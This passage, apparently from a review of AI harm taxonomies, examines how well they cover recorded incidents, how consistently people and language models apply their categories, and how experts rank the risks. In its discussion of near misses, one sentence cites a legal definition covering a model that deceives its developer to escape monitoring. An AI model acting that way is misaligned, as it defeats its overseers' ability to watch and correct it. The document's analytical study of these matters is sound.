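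The average coverage depends on how finely the MIT team divided the subject. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported an average of 34% of 23 subdomains for the original review. The team later added multi-agent risks, which are harms that arise when AI systems interact, and only 7% of frameworks mention these. Adding a rarely mentioned subdomain lowers the coverage of nearly every framework, even though the frameworks haven't changed.

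The MIT taxonomy's coverage of the literature is a nearly circular measure, because the team fitted its categories to the same risks it then classified. Slattery and colleagues could place 87% of the risks they extracted in a domain. The rest lacked detail or did not meet their definition of a risk, so excluding them would raise coverage to 100%. A fair test would use other risks, and the late addition of multi-agent risks suggests that it would find some gaps.

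The MIT AI Risk Repository team has also used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents cover each subdomain. The documents come from AGORA, a dataset maintained by CSET. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency had the most coverage. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentrated power and environmental harm had the least. Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals. The model also tended to credit documents with covering a risk when they only used governance language, so the ranking of subdomains is probably more reliable than the coverage scores themselves.

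Comparing the two bodies of text shows which neglected risks might benefit from a better taxonomy. AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both, so some policymakers may not have thought of them. But in April 2025, 41% of frameworks mentioned concentrated power and 38% mentioned environmental harm, so legislators who leave these out already have categories for them. A longer list of harms would not address their reasons, which may be that they think competition or environmental law already deals with the problem, or that they lack the votes.

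### Tests on recorded incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of existing categories against incidents. It covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and its coding began with the combined categories of two earlier harm taxonomies. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

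They ended with 41 harms, only one of which was missing from all the earlier work they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI-generated material floods a place intended for human work. For example, several magazines had closed online submissions because editors could not keep up with poor AI-written stories.

This is good evidence that earlier researchers together had named nearly every kind of generative AI harm that reaches the news, but it doesn't show that any one taxonomy had. The test was also somewhat easy, because the designers of one of the two starting taxonomies had already tried it on public incidents. Li and colleagues recorded at most the two most severe harms per incident, so they could have missed a lesser harm that fit no category.

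Gaps are more likely when the victims differ from the people the designers had in mind. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. They could not assign a category of harm to the individual child in 112 cases, so coverage was about 92%. The reports of those cases contained too little information, so extra categories would not have helped.

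The broad categories that Jiao and colleagues borrowed from general taxonomies mostly worked, but they had to add more specific types within them, such as sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 475 incidents in the largest category, "representation, dignity and social identity". Without the new types, the broad categories would have covered the same incidents, but a reader could not have told whether an incident involved a crude stereotype or a fake nude image of a classmate.

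Rao and colleagues compared the attention people give to each kind of risk with the incidents on record. They collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The researchers used a language model to extract the risks from the rest. They compared 37,401 mentions, including repeats, with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

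| MIT domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues concluded that both groups have blind spots for misuse and misinformation. The developers' gap on misuse is large, but only about a tenth of their mentions are distinct, so their column reflects a few texts that many people copied. For researchers, "blind spot" seems too strong a term for a difference of emphasis, since they had a category for misuse and devoted 17% of their entries to it.

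### What the news leaves out

All these incident counts depend on what becomes public. If harm of type i makes up a share pᵢ of all harms, and someone records a given case of it with probability rᵢ, its share of the database will be

pᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ

Suppose deepfake fraud makes up 20% of harms and the gradual loss of skills at work makes up 80%. If databases record one fraud in ten but only one case of lost skills in a thousand, fraud will make up 96% of recorded harms. A taxonomy with no category for lost skills would then cover 96% of recorded harms but only 20% of actual ones.

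Nobody knows the real values of rᵢ, but researchers agree on which are likely to be low. Li and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sensational and easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonation, and to under-represent problems in how companies collect data or build safeguards. People who use AI at work or university without permission also have reason to hide it. Allmendinger and colleagues add that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Jiao and colleagues point out that a child's dependence on a chatbot grows in private and rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

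Slow harms are also hard to record because of how databases define an incident. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC requires it to be sudden, so harm that builds up over years is unlikely to qualify even if it is widely reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of each incident, uses ten categories of harm from CSET and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. Its designers acknowledge that, even with these additions, a scale for single incidents cannot capture diffuse harm such as the displacement of workers.

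Deleting a category because news reports contain no examples of it would be a mistake. Jiao and colleagues found no incidents under several types in their codebook, including desensitisation, energy consumption and air pollution. A designer who applied Nickerson and colleagues' rule against empty categories to news reports would remove the harms that news reports are least likely to cover.

The bias also makes it hard to judge whether the researchers' interest in socioeconomic and environmental harm is justified. Such harm made up 18% of their risks but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues see this as foresight, since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers were exaggerating these harms. Employment statistics, surveys and measurements of electricity use could help settle the question, but more news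 reports probably could not.

Companies' internal records would fill some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors would have missed many of these incidents or found them late.

### Whether earlier lists anticipated later incidents

A taxonomy's designers know about past incidents, so a stricter test would take the taxonomy as it stood on a certain date and apply it only to incidents that happened afterwards. People with no stake in the result would classify the incidents, with "none of these" as an option. None of the studies above did this.

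The closest study is by Allmendinger and colleagues, who tested companies' disclosures instead of taxonomies. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used language models to assign MIT subdomains to the incidents and to the AI risks described in 18,229 filings. They then checked whether each company had disclosed a risk in the relevant subdomain before its incident occurred.

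Companies had done so for 45% of the 1,901 incidents. The figure was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but 1% for what the researchers call social system harms (disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentrated power). To estimate the rates expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents within each year, which gave 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms. So companies anticipated system failures only a little more often than chance would predict, and social system harms far less often.

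Companies appear to anticipate more incidents than they used to, 57% since 2023 compared with 28% before, but much of the increase may come from boilerplate. Companies added AI risks to their filings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% of the additions followed a similar incident at the same company within the previous year. The researchers checked a sample of matches and found that almost half relied on general statements, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", that would fit nearly any incident.

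The study also shows that broader categories make disclosure look more complete. With the 24 subdomains, 50% of incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. With the seven domains this fell to 42%, and it would fall to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counted. For social system harms, switching from subdomains to domains cut the figure from 98% to 58%, although the filings were the same.

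This is an imperfect test of foresight, because a company may foresee a harm but leave it out of a securities filing if it would cost investors nothing. The result is better evidence that a list's purpose determines its gaps. A securities filing can reasonably cover only risks to investors, but that is too narrow for a harm taxonomy.

### Harms without precedent

Incident records cannot confirm a category for a harm that has never happened, such as an AI-designed pathogen that kills millions, but the absence of that harm from the records is only weak evidence against the category. If a database of n incidents contains no event of a certain kind, then even assuming that incidents are independent draws from an unchanging process, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that such events make up less than about 3/n of the total (the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05). For 9,000 incidents, that is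 one in 3,000. A harm that occurred at that rate and did 30,000 times as much damage as the average other incident would do about ten times as much damage as all the others combined. The process also changes over time, because new AI systems can do things that earlier ones could not.

Near misses are another kind of evidence that can support such a category. They show that some of the steps towards a disaster have already occurred, though not whether the remaining steps would have followed. Definitions differ on whether to record them. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, while California's "critical safety incident" includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. They also found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries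 record theirs routinely.

Evaluations, in which developers or outside testers probe a model under controlled conditions, can show whether it is capable of something dangerous. But as Sidhu and colleagues observe, these evaluations test for failures that somebody has anticipated. They are useful for checking whether a listed category belongs in the taxonomy, but much less useful for finding missing categories.

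Causal models can suggest categories with no precedent. Li and colleagues describe two methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list each function of a system, the ways it could go wrong, and the causes and effects of each failure. In system theoretic process analysis, they map the parts of a system and their interactions, which works better for failures that no single part would produce. Once analysts have a chain of steps that leads to a catastrophe, they can look for evidence on each step separately, using evaluations for some and near misses for others.

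The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before it. Errors multiply too, so analysts who could be wrong by a factor of three on each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of 81 overall. Causal models are therefore a better guide to whether a catastrophe belongs on a checklist than to how much money to spend on preventing it. A plausible route to enormous harm is reason enough to include a catastrophe on the list.

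For AI welfare, even a perfect record of how people treat AI systems would not show whether any system had been harmed, because that depends on whether it can have experiences. Slattery and colleagues cite this uncertainty, rather than incidents, as the reason to pay attention to the subject until researchers can confidently rule out sentience.

### When a gap matters

A missing category is costly only if it leads someone to do the wrong thing. The expected cost of a gap for one decision is roughly

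p · m · Δ

where p is the probability that the missing harm arises, m is the probability that the decision-maker would overlook it without a category, and Δ is the extra harm that the right response would avert. A gap that affects 10% of cases costs nothing if the usual safeguard works equally well for them (Δ = 0). A gap that affects 1% of cases costs half a unit per case if people overlook the harm half the time and each oversight costs 100 units.

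Two cases that Jiao and colleagues describe show how Δ can be large. At a school in Spain, students used an app to create fake nude images of girls they went to school with. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users, such as an age check, could not have protected them. In the other case, a fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot. A filter that examined each message separately might have found nothing to block, and Jiao and colleagues recommend assessing whole conversations. A taxonomy with only "toxic content" or "psychological harm" would cover both cases, but it would not point to safeguards for people who don't use the app or to the assessment of whole conversations. Nobody has tested how well these safeguards work, but they are clearly different from an ordinary content filter.

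Other gaps matter much less. A team that builds software to read X-rays is little worse off if its checklist omits AI-written stories flooding magazines, because nothing the team decides would affect that. Similarly, a bank is little worse off if its lending rules omit AI welfare. A gap may also do no harm if the people using the taxonomy would think of the risk anyway, as most security engineers would think of a cyberattack.

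The way people use the taxonomy affects m. Someone with a checklist can still notice a harm that isn't on it and write it in. Where a category triggers a legal duty, noticing the harm may not be enough, because a company doesn't have to report an event outside the definition. Someone who reads only a database's totals can't notice the harm, because the totals already count those cases under "other" or in the wrong category.

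Coverage is therefore most useful when an evaluator measures it on the harms a particular user has to deal with and weights those harms by what the user could do about them. A schools regulator choosing between two taxonomies would learn more by trying both on a hundred cases involving children, including some of dependency and faked images, than by counting how many of the 24 subdomains each mentions.

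## Whether different people assign the same categories

Even a taxonomy that covers every harm a schools regulator deals with may be of little help if one official files an incident under "malicious use" and a colleague files it under "poor oversight". Researchers measure this agreement, called inter-rater reliability, by having at least two people label the same cases independently and then comparing the labels.

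### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement is luck. If 95% of incidents are malfunctions, two people who write "malfunction" almost every time will nearly always agree, even if neither reads the reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category.

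In the earlier example, 60% of cases are malfunctions and 40% are misuse. If two raters each mislabel 20% of each kind, independently, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and with only two categories their wrong labels match, so they agree on 68%. Each rater writes "malfunction" in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of cases and "misuse" in 44%, so they would agree by chance in 0.56² + 0.44², or about 51%. Kappa is therefore about 0.35.

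Using either rater's labels averts 2 extra units of harm per case, half the 4 that perfect labels would avert, even though most researchers would call that level of agreement poor.

| Cases each rater mislabels | Raw agreement | Kappa | Decision value of one rater's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 4 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.63 | 3 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.35 | 2 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.15 | 1 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.04 | 0 |

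As raters make more errors, kappa at first falls faster than the value of their ratings to a decision-maker. Kappa compares two fallible raters, so both people's errors lower it, while a decision-maker who relies on one rater is affected only by that rater's errors.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement that researchers observe, and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect if they shuffled all the raters' labels at random. In the example, alpha is also about 0.35. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing data. On an ordered scale, it can also treat "severe" against "catastrophic" as a smaller disagreement than "negligible" against "catastrophic".

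Jiao and colleagues cite Krippendorff's convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. These thresholds aren't based on any analysis of decisions. In the example, raters who mislabel 10% of cases would score below 0.67, although their labels keep three-quarters of the value.

When a case can have several labels, some researchers use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number that either chose. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance agreement, so a Jaccard index of 0.7 is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.7.

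### Agreement on real incidents

The most detailed figures are for a taxonomy of how organisations respond to incidents, not of the harms themselves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extended an MIT taxonomy of mitigations to 32 subcategories, including lawsuits, investigations and denial. A language model extracted the reported responses from news articles. Two annotators then labelled the responses in 300 records, using up to five labels per record, without seeing each other's labels or the model's. They chose exactly the same labels for 81 records, or 27%. Calculated from the same annotations, the pooled Jaccard index was 0.66 and the pooled kappa was 0.76.

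The pooled figures hide large differences between subcategories.

| Subcategory | Records where both annotators used it | Records where only one did | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact management | 10 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Court and law-enforcement interventions | 50 | 8 | 97% | 0.91 |
| Content safety controls | 49 | 30 | 90% | 0.70 |
| Societal impact assessment | 20 | 27 | 91% | 0.55 |
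| Conflict-of-interest protections | 1 | 9 | 97% | 0.17 |

Raw agreement was 97% for both court interventions and conflict-of-interest protections, but kappa was 0.91 for court interventions and 0.17 for conflict-of-interest protections. Almost all the agreement on conflicts of interest comes from 290 records where neither annotator used the label. At least one annotator used it on ten records, and they agreed on only one of those, so the low kappa is fair. It also depends on so few records that one more match would have raised it to 0.32. Categories for public events, such as lawsuits, mostly had higher kappas than categories that require a judgement about a measure's purpose.

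The annotators worked from the extracted list of responses, so they could not disagree about what the original article reported, which probably raised agreement. But they saw only the names of the 32 subcategories, not the definitions, which probably lowered it. The study therefore measures how consistently people interpret the names and does not test the definitions.

Jiao and colleagues tested harm categories more directly. Two team members independently coded the incidents involving children, and the researchers compared their codes for a random 150 incidents before the coders resolved their disagreements. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking cases where the harm was plausible but unconfirmed. The researchers treat all their findings about failures as provisional. The distinction between improper and malicious use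 was among the hardest for the coders. It matters for prevention because careless users and attackers call for different safeguards.

Other tests are much smaller. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) had three of the designers of an AI security taxonomy tag five incidents. The Jaccard index averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The designers disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Five incidents are enough to find confusing questions in a draft, but not to predict how outsiders would use the finished version.

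*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group developing the AIAAIC Repository's taxonomy made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, in nine rounds between February and April 2024. The group calculated alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, for each incident and used it to find and rewrite contentious definitions. They expected the average alpha to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved, but the paper's account of the rounds gives no alphas, so readers cannot tell whether it did. A rise could have meant that the definitions were getting clearer, or that the annotators, who also wrote the definitions and met every two weeks, were learning to think alike. Testing the taxonomy on new incidents with annotators from outside the group would separate these explanations, and the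 group acknowledges that it had not yet tried outsiders.

To reduce variation between annotators, CSET keeps its definitions in one place and publishes a detailed annotation guide. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, a page for one annotator's labels, two people classify every incident independently, colleagues review their work, and a random selection goes through a further quality check. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them. They don't say how large the reduction was. It can't be calculated from the reviewed labels, because review removes the disagreements that a reliability study needs to count.

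### A perfect score

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy with six classes of AI failure. Bajaj labelled a set of incidents, and a machine-learning engineer who had not seen those labels then classified 20 of the incidents and chose the same class as Bajaj each time.

The main problem with this result is the design of the test. The raters compared only the six broad classes, not the 26 subclasses, and one of the six was missing from the sample because Bajaj had found no real incident to represent it. The engineer worked from the descriptions in Bajaj's dataset, and a description can reveal the expected class. In one borderline case, both raters chose the class that matched the cause named in the description. The engineer also wrote a paper that Bajaj cites, as Bajaj discloses. Luck could also have contributed to the result, but this matters less. If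 the true rate of agreement were 86%, a run of 20 matches would occur about one time in twenty, and kappa would still be high, at about 0.82.

The result shows that two specialists can apply six broad classes to prepared summaries. It is weak evidence of whether a regulator's staff, reading messy news reports, would agree on the narrower categories that might guide a repair.

### Why people disagree

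Annotators sometimes disagree because the incident report doesn't contain the answer. News stories usually state who was hurt but seldom how the system worked, which may be why Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed more about harms than about failures. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that outsiders cannot get from facts that nobody can recover, for example because a system's logs were destroyed. Mandatory reporting would help with the first kind but not the second. Training can't supply missing facts, but it can teach annotators to record "unknown" or to mark a label as "potential", as GMF annotators do.

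Annotators can also disagree about what counts as one case. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or a separate incident for each family. Even a narrow definition may not settle such questions. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ask analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. In one test, they used a language model to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database but estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few entries each described large numbers of people.

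Overlapping definitions are easier to fix. Sidhu and colleagues note that overlap allows reasonable people to classify the same incident differently, and a written rule can often settle which category takes priority. But the rules also need checking. Popchanovska and colleagues have a rule that puts a regulator's fine under legal action and voluntary compensation under financial remedies, but one of their worked examples puts a regulator's fine under both, so an annotator who read the full instructions could defend either answer.

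Across the 300 records, the two annotators differed over 486 labels, 334 of which only the second annotator had assigned. Much of the apparent disagreement about categories was therefore a difference in strictness. A rule about how generously to assign labels might have helped. Practice on shared examples, with feedback, is a standard way to reduce this kind of difference.

Disagreement between raters is hardest to remove when it comes from differences in values. Intangible harm often depends on social norms, and Paeth and colleagues attribute some of the remaining variation in CSET's labels to annotators' cultural and personal experience. *LITMUS* (2026), which produces "risk cards" describing how a use of AI might cause harm, also links low agreement to subjectivity and to the rater's own social position. Training could lead all annotators to apply the label "demeaning" to images in the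 same way, which would raise kappa, but the people depicted might still disagree with them. For these categories, publishing the split between raters would give a regulator more information than a single agreed label.

### Language models as raters

A language model doesn't tire, so it can apply one interpretation of a category to thousands of incidents, but whether that interpretation matches people's has varied between studies. When Bieringer and colleagues tried ChatGPT on their security taxonomy, its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the coders. They concluded that such models should only support human annotation. *LITMUS* used GPT-4o to judge 50 samples that three people had already labelled. Its agreement with the majority on relevance was also about 0.55, this time on a chance-corrected measure called AC1, and was again lower than the agreement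 among the people.

In contrast, Popchanovska and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agreed with each of two annotators (pooled kappa 0.84 and 0.88) more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.76). Better models may explain part of the change, but the tasks also differ. GPT-5-mini chose from a fixed list of names, whereas the tags for the security taxonomy were open-ended.

A model could agree with each of two people more than they agree with each other because it makes fewer mistakes. If two annotators each mislabel 20% of cases in the malfunction and misuse example, a model mislabels 10%, and all the errors are independent, the model will agree with each person on 74% of cases and the people will agree with each other on 68%. But a model that always gave the most conventional reading of a category's name would produce the same pattern, even where that reading conflicted with the taxonomy's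 definition. Popchanovska and colleagues accept that agreement does not prove every label correct. Their results still make a good case for using the model to count responses across thousands of records, where hiring a third careful rater would be too expensive.

Running a model several times removes only some of its errors. Rao and colleagues had a language model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This filters out labels that appear by chance in one run. It doesn't correct for a definition that the model misapplies, because the same error will probably appear in all three runs.

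Comparing labels from different models is a stronger check. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* had three models independently sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk or "out of scope". It treats unanimous labels as more reliable and disagreements as a sign that a case is ambiguous. The disagreements also indicate which cases human reviewers should focus on. Models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes, so a unanimous label could be wrong.

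Agreement between raters can also overstate reliability when they review labels suggested by a model. For *RiskNet*, two experts independently reviewed a language model's suggested labels for each of 2,285 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.74. Suppose that in half the cases in the running example, both raters accept the model's label without thought, and that the model is wrong as often as they are. Kappa would rise from 0.35 to about 0.68, with no improvement in accuracy. Nobody knows how often this happened in RiskNet, but having the experts label a sample with the suggestions hidden would show how much the suggestions affected agreement.

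A model can agree with expert consensus as often as two experts agree with each other and still be less accurate than either expert, because a consensus usually contains fewer errors than one expert's labels. If two experts each err on 20% of two-category cases, and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases. If their consensus errs on 10%, a model that also matches it on 68% of cases is wrong on more than a quarter of them, assuming the model's errors are independent of the consensus's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes this kind of comparison when it states that the model that rates severity for its Incident Tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It says an article on this is forthcoming.

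Language models can remove random inconsistency and, with clear rules, some confusion between overlapping categories. They cannot supply facts that are missing from a report. On questions of value, using one model in place of several people makes the labels more uniform but hides the disagreement between those people.

### Whether reliability makes a taxonomy useful

When two people give a case different labels and only one label can be correct, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 32% of cases, their average error rate must therefore be at least 16%. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, since two people can agree on every case and be wrong about all of them.

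Low reliability makes a taxonomy useless only in extreme cases. In the running example, labels with a kappa of 0.04 have no decision value, but labels with a kappa of 0.35 still have half the value of perfect labels. Adding raters can recover more. If three people label each case and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 20% to about 10% and the decision value rises from 2 units to nearly 3. This works only if the raters' errors are independent, and ten raters reading the same incomplete article may all make the same wrong guess.

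Low reliability also matters more for some uses than for others. With 20% error, a count of incidents would show 56% malfunctions instead of 60%, which is close enough for many purposes. A checklist can help people think of risks even if they disagree about which category each risk belongs in. Disagreement is much more serious where a category triggers a legal duty, because two companies with the same problem could face different obligations.

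Two raters can have a low kappa even when each labels well. Bajaj's raters saw cases in which a chatbot had invented legal advice or citations. These could go under model failure, because of the mechanism, or under safety and compliance, because of the legal consequences. If one rater always sorted by mechanism and the other by consequence, they would disagree on every such case, though an engineer could use the first rater's labels and a lawyer the second's. Recording both labels would resolve this without abandoning the taxonomy.

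High reliability does not make a taxonomy good. Annotators could sort incidents by the first letter of the company's name with a kappa of 1, but those categories would not help anyone prevent incidents. Agreement can also hide a shared mistake. If two annotators follow the same faulty rule and mislabel the same 40% of malfunctions and misuse, their labels have no decision value even though their kappa is 1.

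A taxonomy can also get a high agreement score by leaving out useful distinctions. Jiao and colleagues could probably raise their alpha by merging improper and malicious use, but readers could then no longer tell careless users from attackers. Similarly, their rule for cases with several failures is that coders record only the one closest to the harm, which makes consistent labeling easier but leaves out other causes. At a high school in the Baltimore area, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders followed the rule and recorded a failure of robustness and reliability. But Jiao and colleagues call the detector's error ordinary and blame the severity of the outcome on the school's procedure, which didn't require a person to check the alert before armed police responded. Someone who saw only the label would try to improve the detector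 and wouldn't know that the procedure needed fixing.

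## Whether the categories agree with expert judgment

Annotators can agree on a label and all be wrong, so an evaluator needs a standard from outside the group, usually expert judgment. Expert agreement can mean that experts approve of a taxonomy's list of categories, that they label cases the same way as its ordinary users, or that they agree on which categories matter most.

| What experts agree on | What this can show | What it leaves open |
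|---|---|---|
| The list of categories | The list has no gap or absurdity that those experts noticed | Whether people can apply the categories or act on them |
| The label for each case | Users apply the definitions as a specialist would | Whether the definitions divide harms in a helpful way |
| The ranking of categories | Where informed people expect the most harm | Whether the boundaries are right, and which safeguards work |

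Approval of the list is the easiest kind of expert agreement to obtain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* quotes six people who praise the AI Risk Repository, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who calls it a valuable database. All six know the field, but the initiative chose which endorsements to print, and none of the six mentions how often the categories failed to fit a case.

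An evaluator learns more from agreement on labels when the expert knows more about the case than the user does. Psychiatrists have a standard like this. Michael First and colleagues (2004), in *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses*, propose comparing a clinician's diagnosis with one that an expert makes from all the data gathered on the patient over time. For an AI incident, the equivalent expert would be an investigator who has read the system's logs and the court documents. A specialist who has read only the same news story as the user has a much smaller advantage.

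### How 272 experts ranked the MIT categories

The main evidence on ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 MIT subdomains. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

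Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Each spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody adds new safeguards:

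| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. It estimated that five would stay above 10% even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. It expected none to fall below 5%.

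The order of the top five means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05. The intervals measure uncertainty about the panel's average, so they understate the disagreement between individual experts, who differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was. When all the experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

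Some ratings depend on the survey's framing. The severity scale had no measure of harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low scores for AI welfare as a judgment that it is unimportant. Experts also didn't always know what to count. One described a kidney-function formula that works worse for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those that the most plausible alternative test would have prevented.

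Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so two of the top five partly count the same danger. The report's main text accepts this overlap, although its supplement describes the categories as mutually exclusive by design.

A ranking of dangers is also not enough to decide what to do, because that depends on which mitigations would work. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this. Suppose one harm would do 100 units of damage and a year's budget would reduce it by 1%, while another would do 20 units and the same budget would reduce it by 30%. Spending the budget on the second would prevent 6 units of damage, compared with 1 for the first. *Expert Survey* (2025) takes this into account by multiplying importance by tractability. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 × 4.22 =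 19.7 out of 25. But because it ranks research areas in AI reliability and security instead of harms, it can't confirm or contradict the MIT ranking.

### From agreement to correctness

People who cite expert agreement in support of a taxonomy usually leave the argument implicit. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The experts agree about the categories.
2. They have the knowledge that the question requires.
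3. They formed their views independently of the taxonomy and of one another.
4. Categories that such experts agree on will help people make better decisions.

Experts agree with each other on some questions. Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most were on it. By that standard, experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". However, the survey fixed the 24 categories in advance, so these results don't show whether experts agree that the categories should exist.

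People who study AI risk are not necessarily good at predicting it. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than those who don't.

The experts' knowledge also has to match the question. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) broke the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four raters, all AI engineers or researchers at one institution, sorted these into requirements about AI-specific risks, processes or documents. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 overall but 0.61 for the AI-risk category, which mattered most for the study. At least one rater saw an AI-specific risk in 44 requirements, but only 27 ended up in that category.

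Even this level of agreement was partly due to the method, because the raters had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements and the team had revised the instructions until kappa on those reached 0.61. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among raters with a shared professional profile measures consistency "rather than … interpretive validity". What a law requires is partly a legal question, and none of the four raters had a legal background. Adding four lawyers from one firm would bring in the missing knowledge, but those lawyers might share a blind spot of their own, so the useful comparison is between the two professions' ratings.

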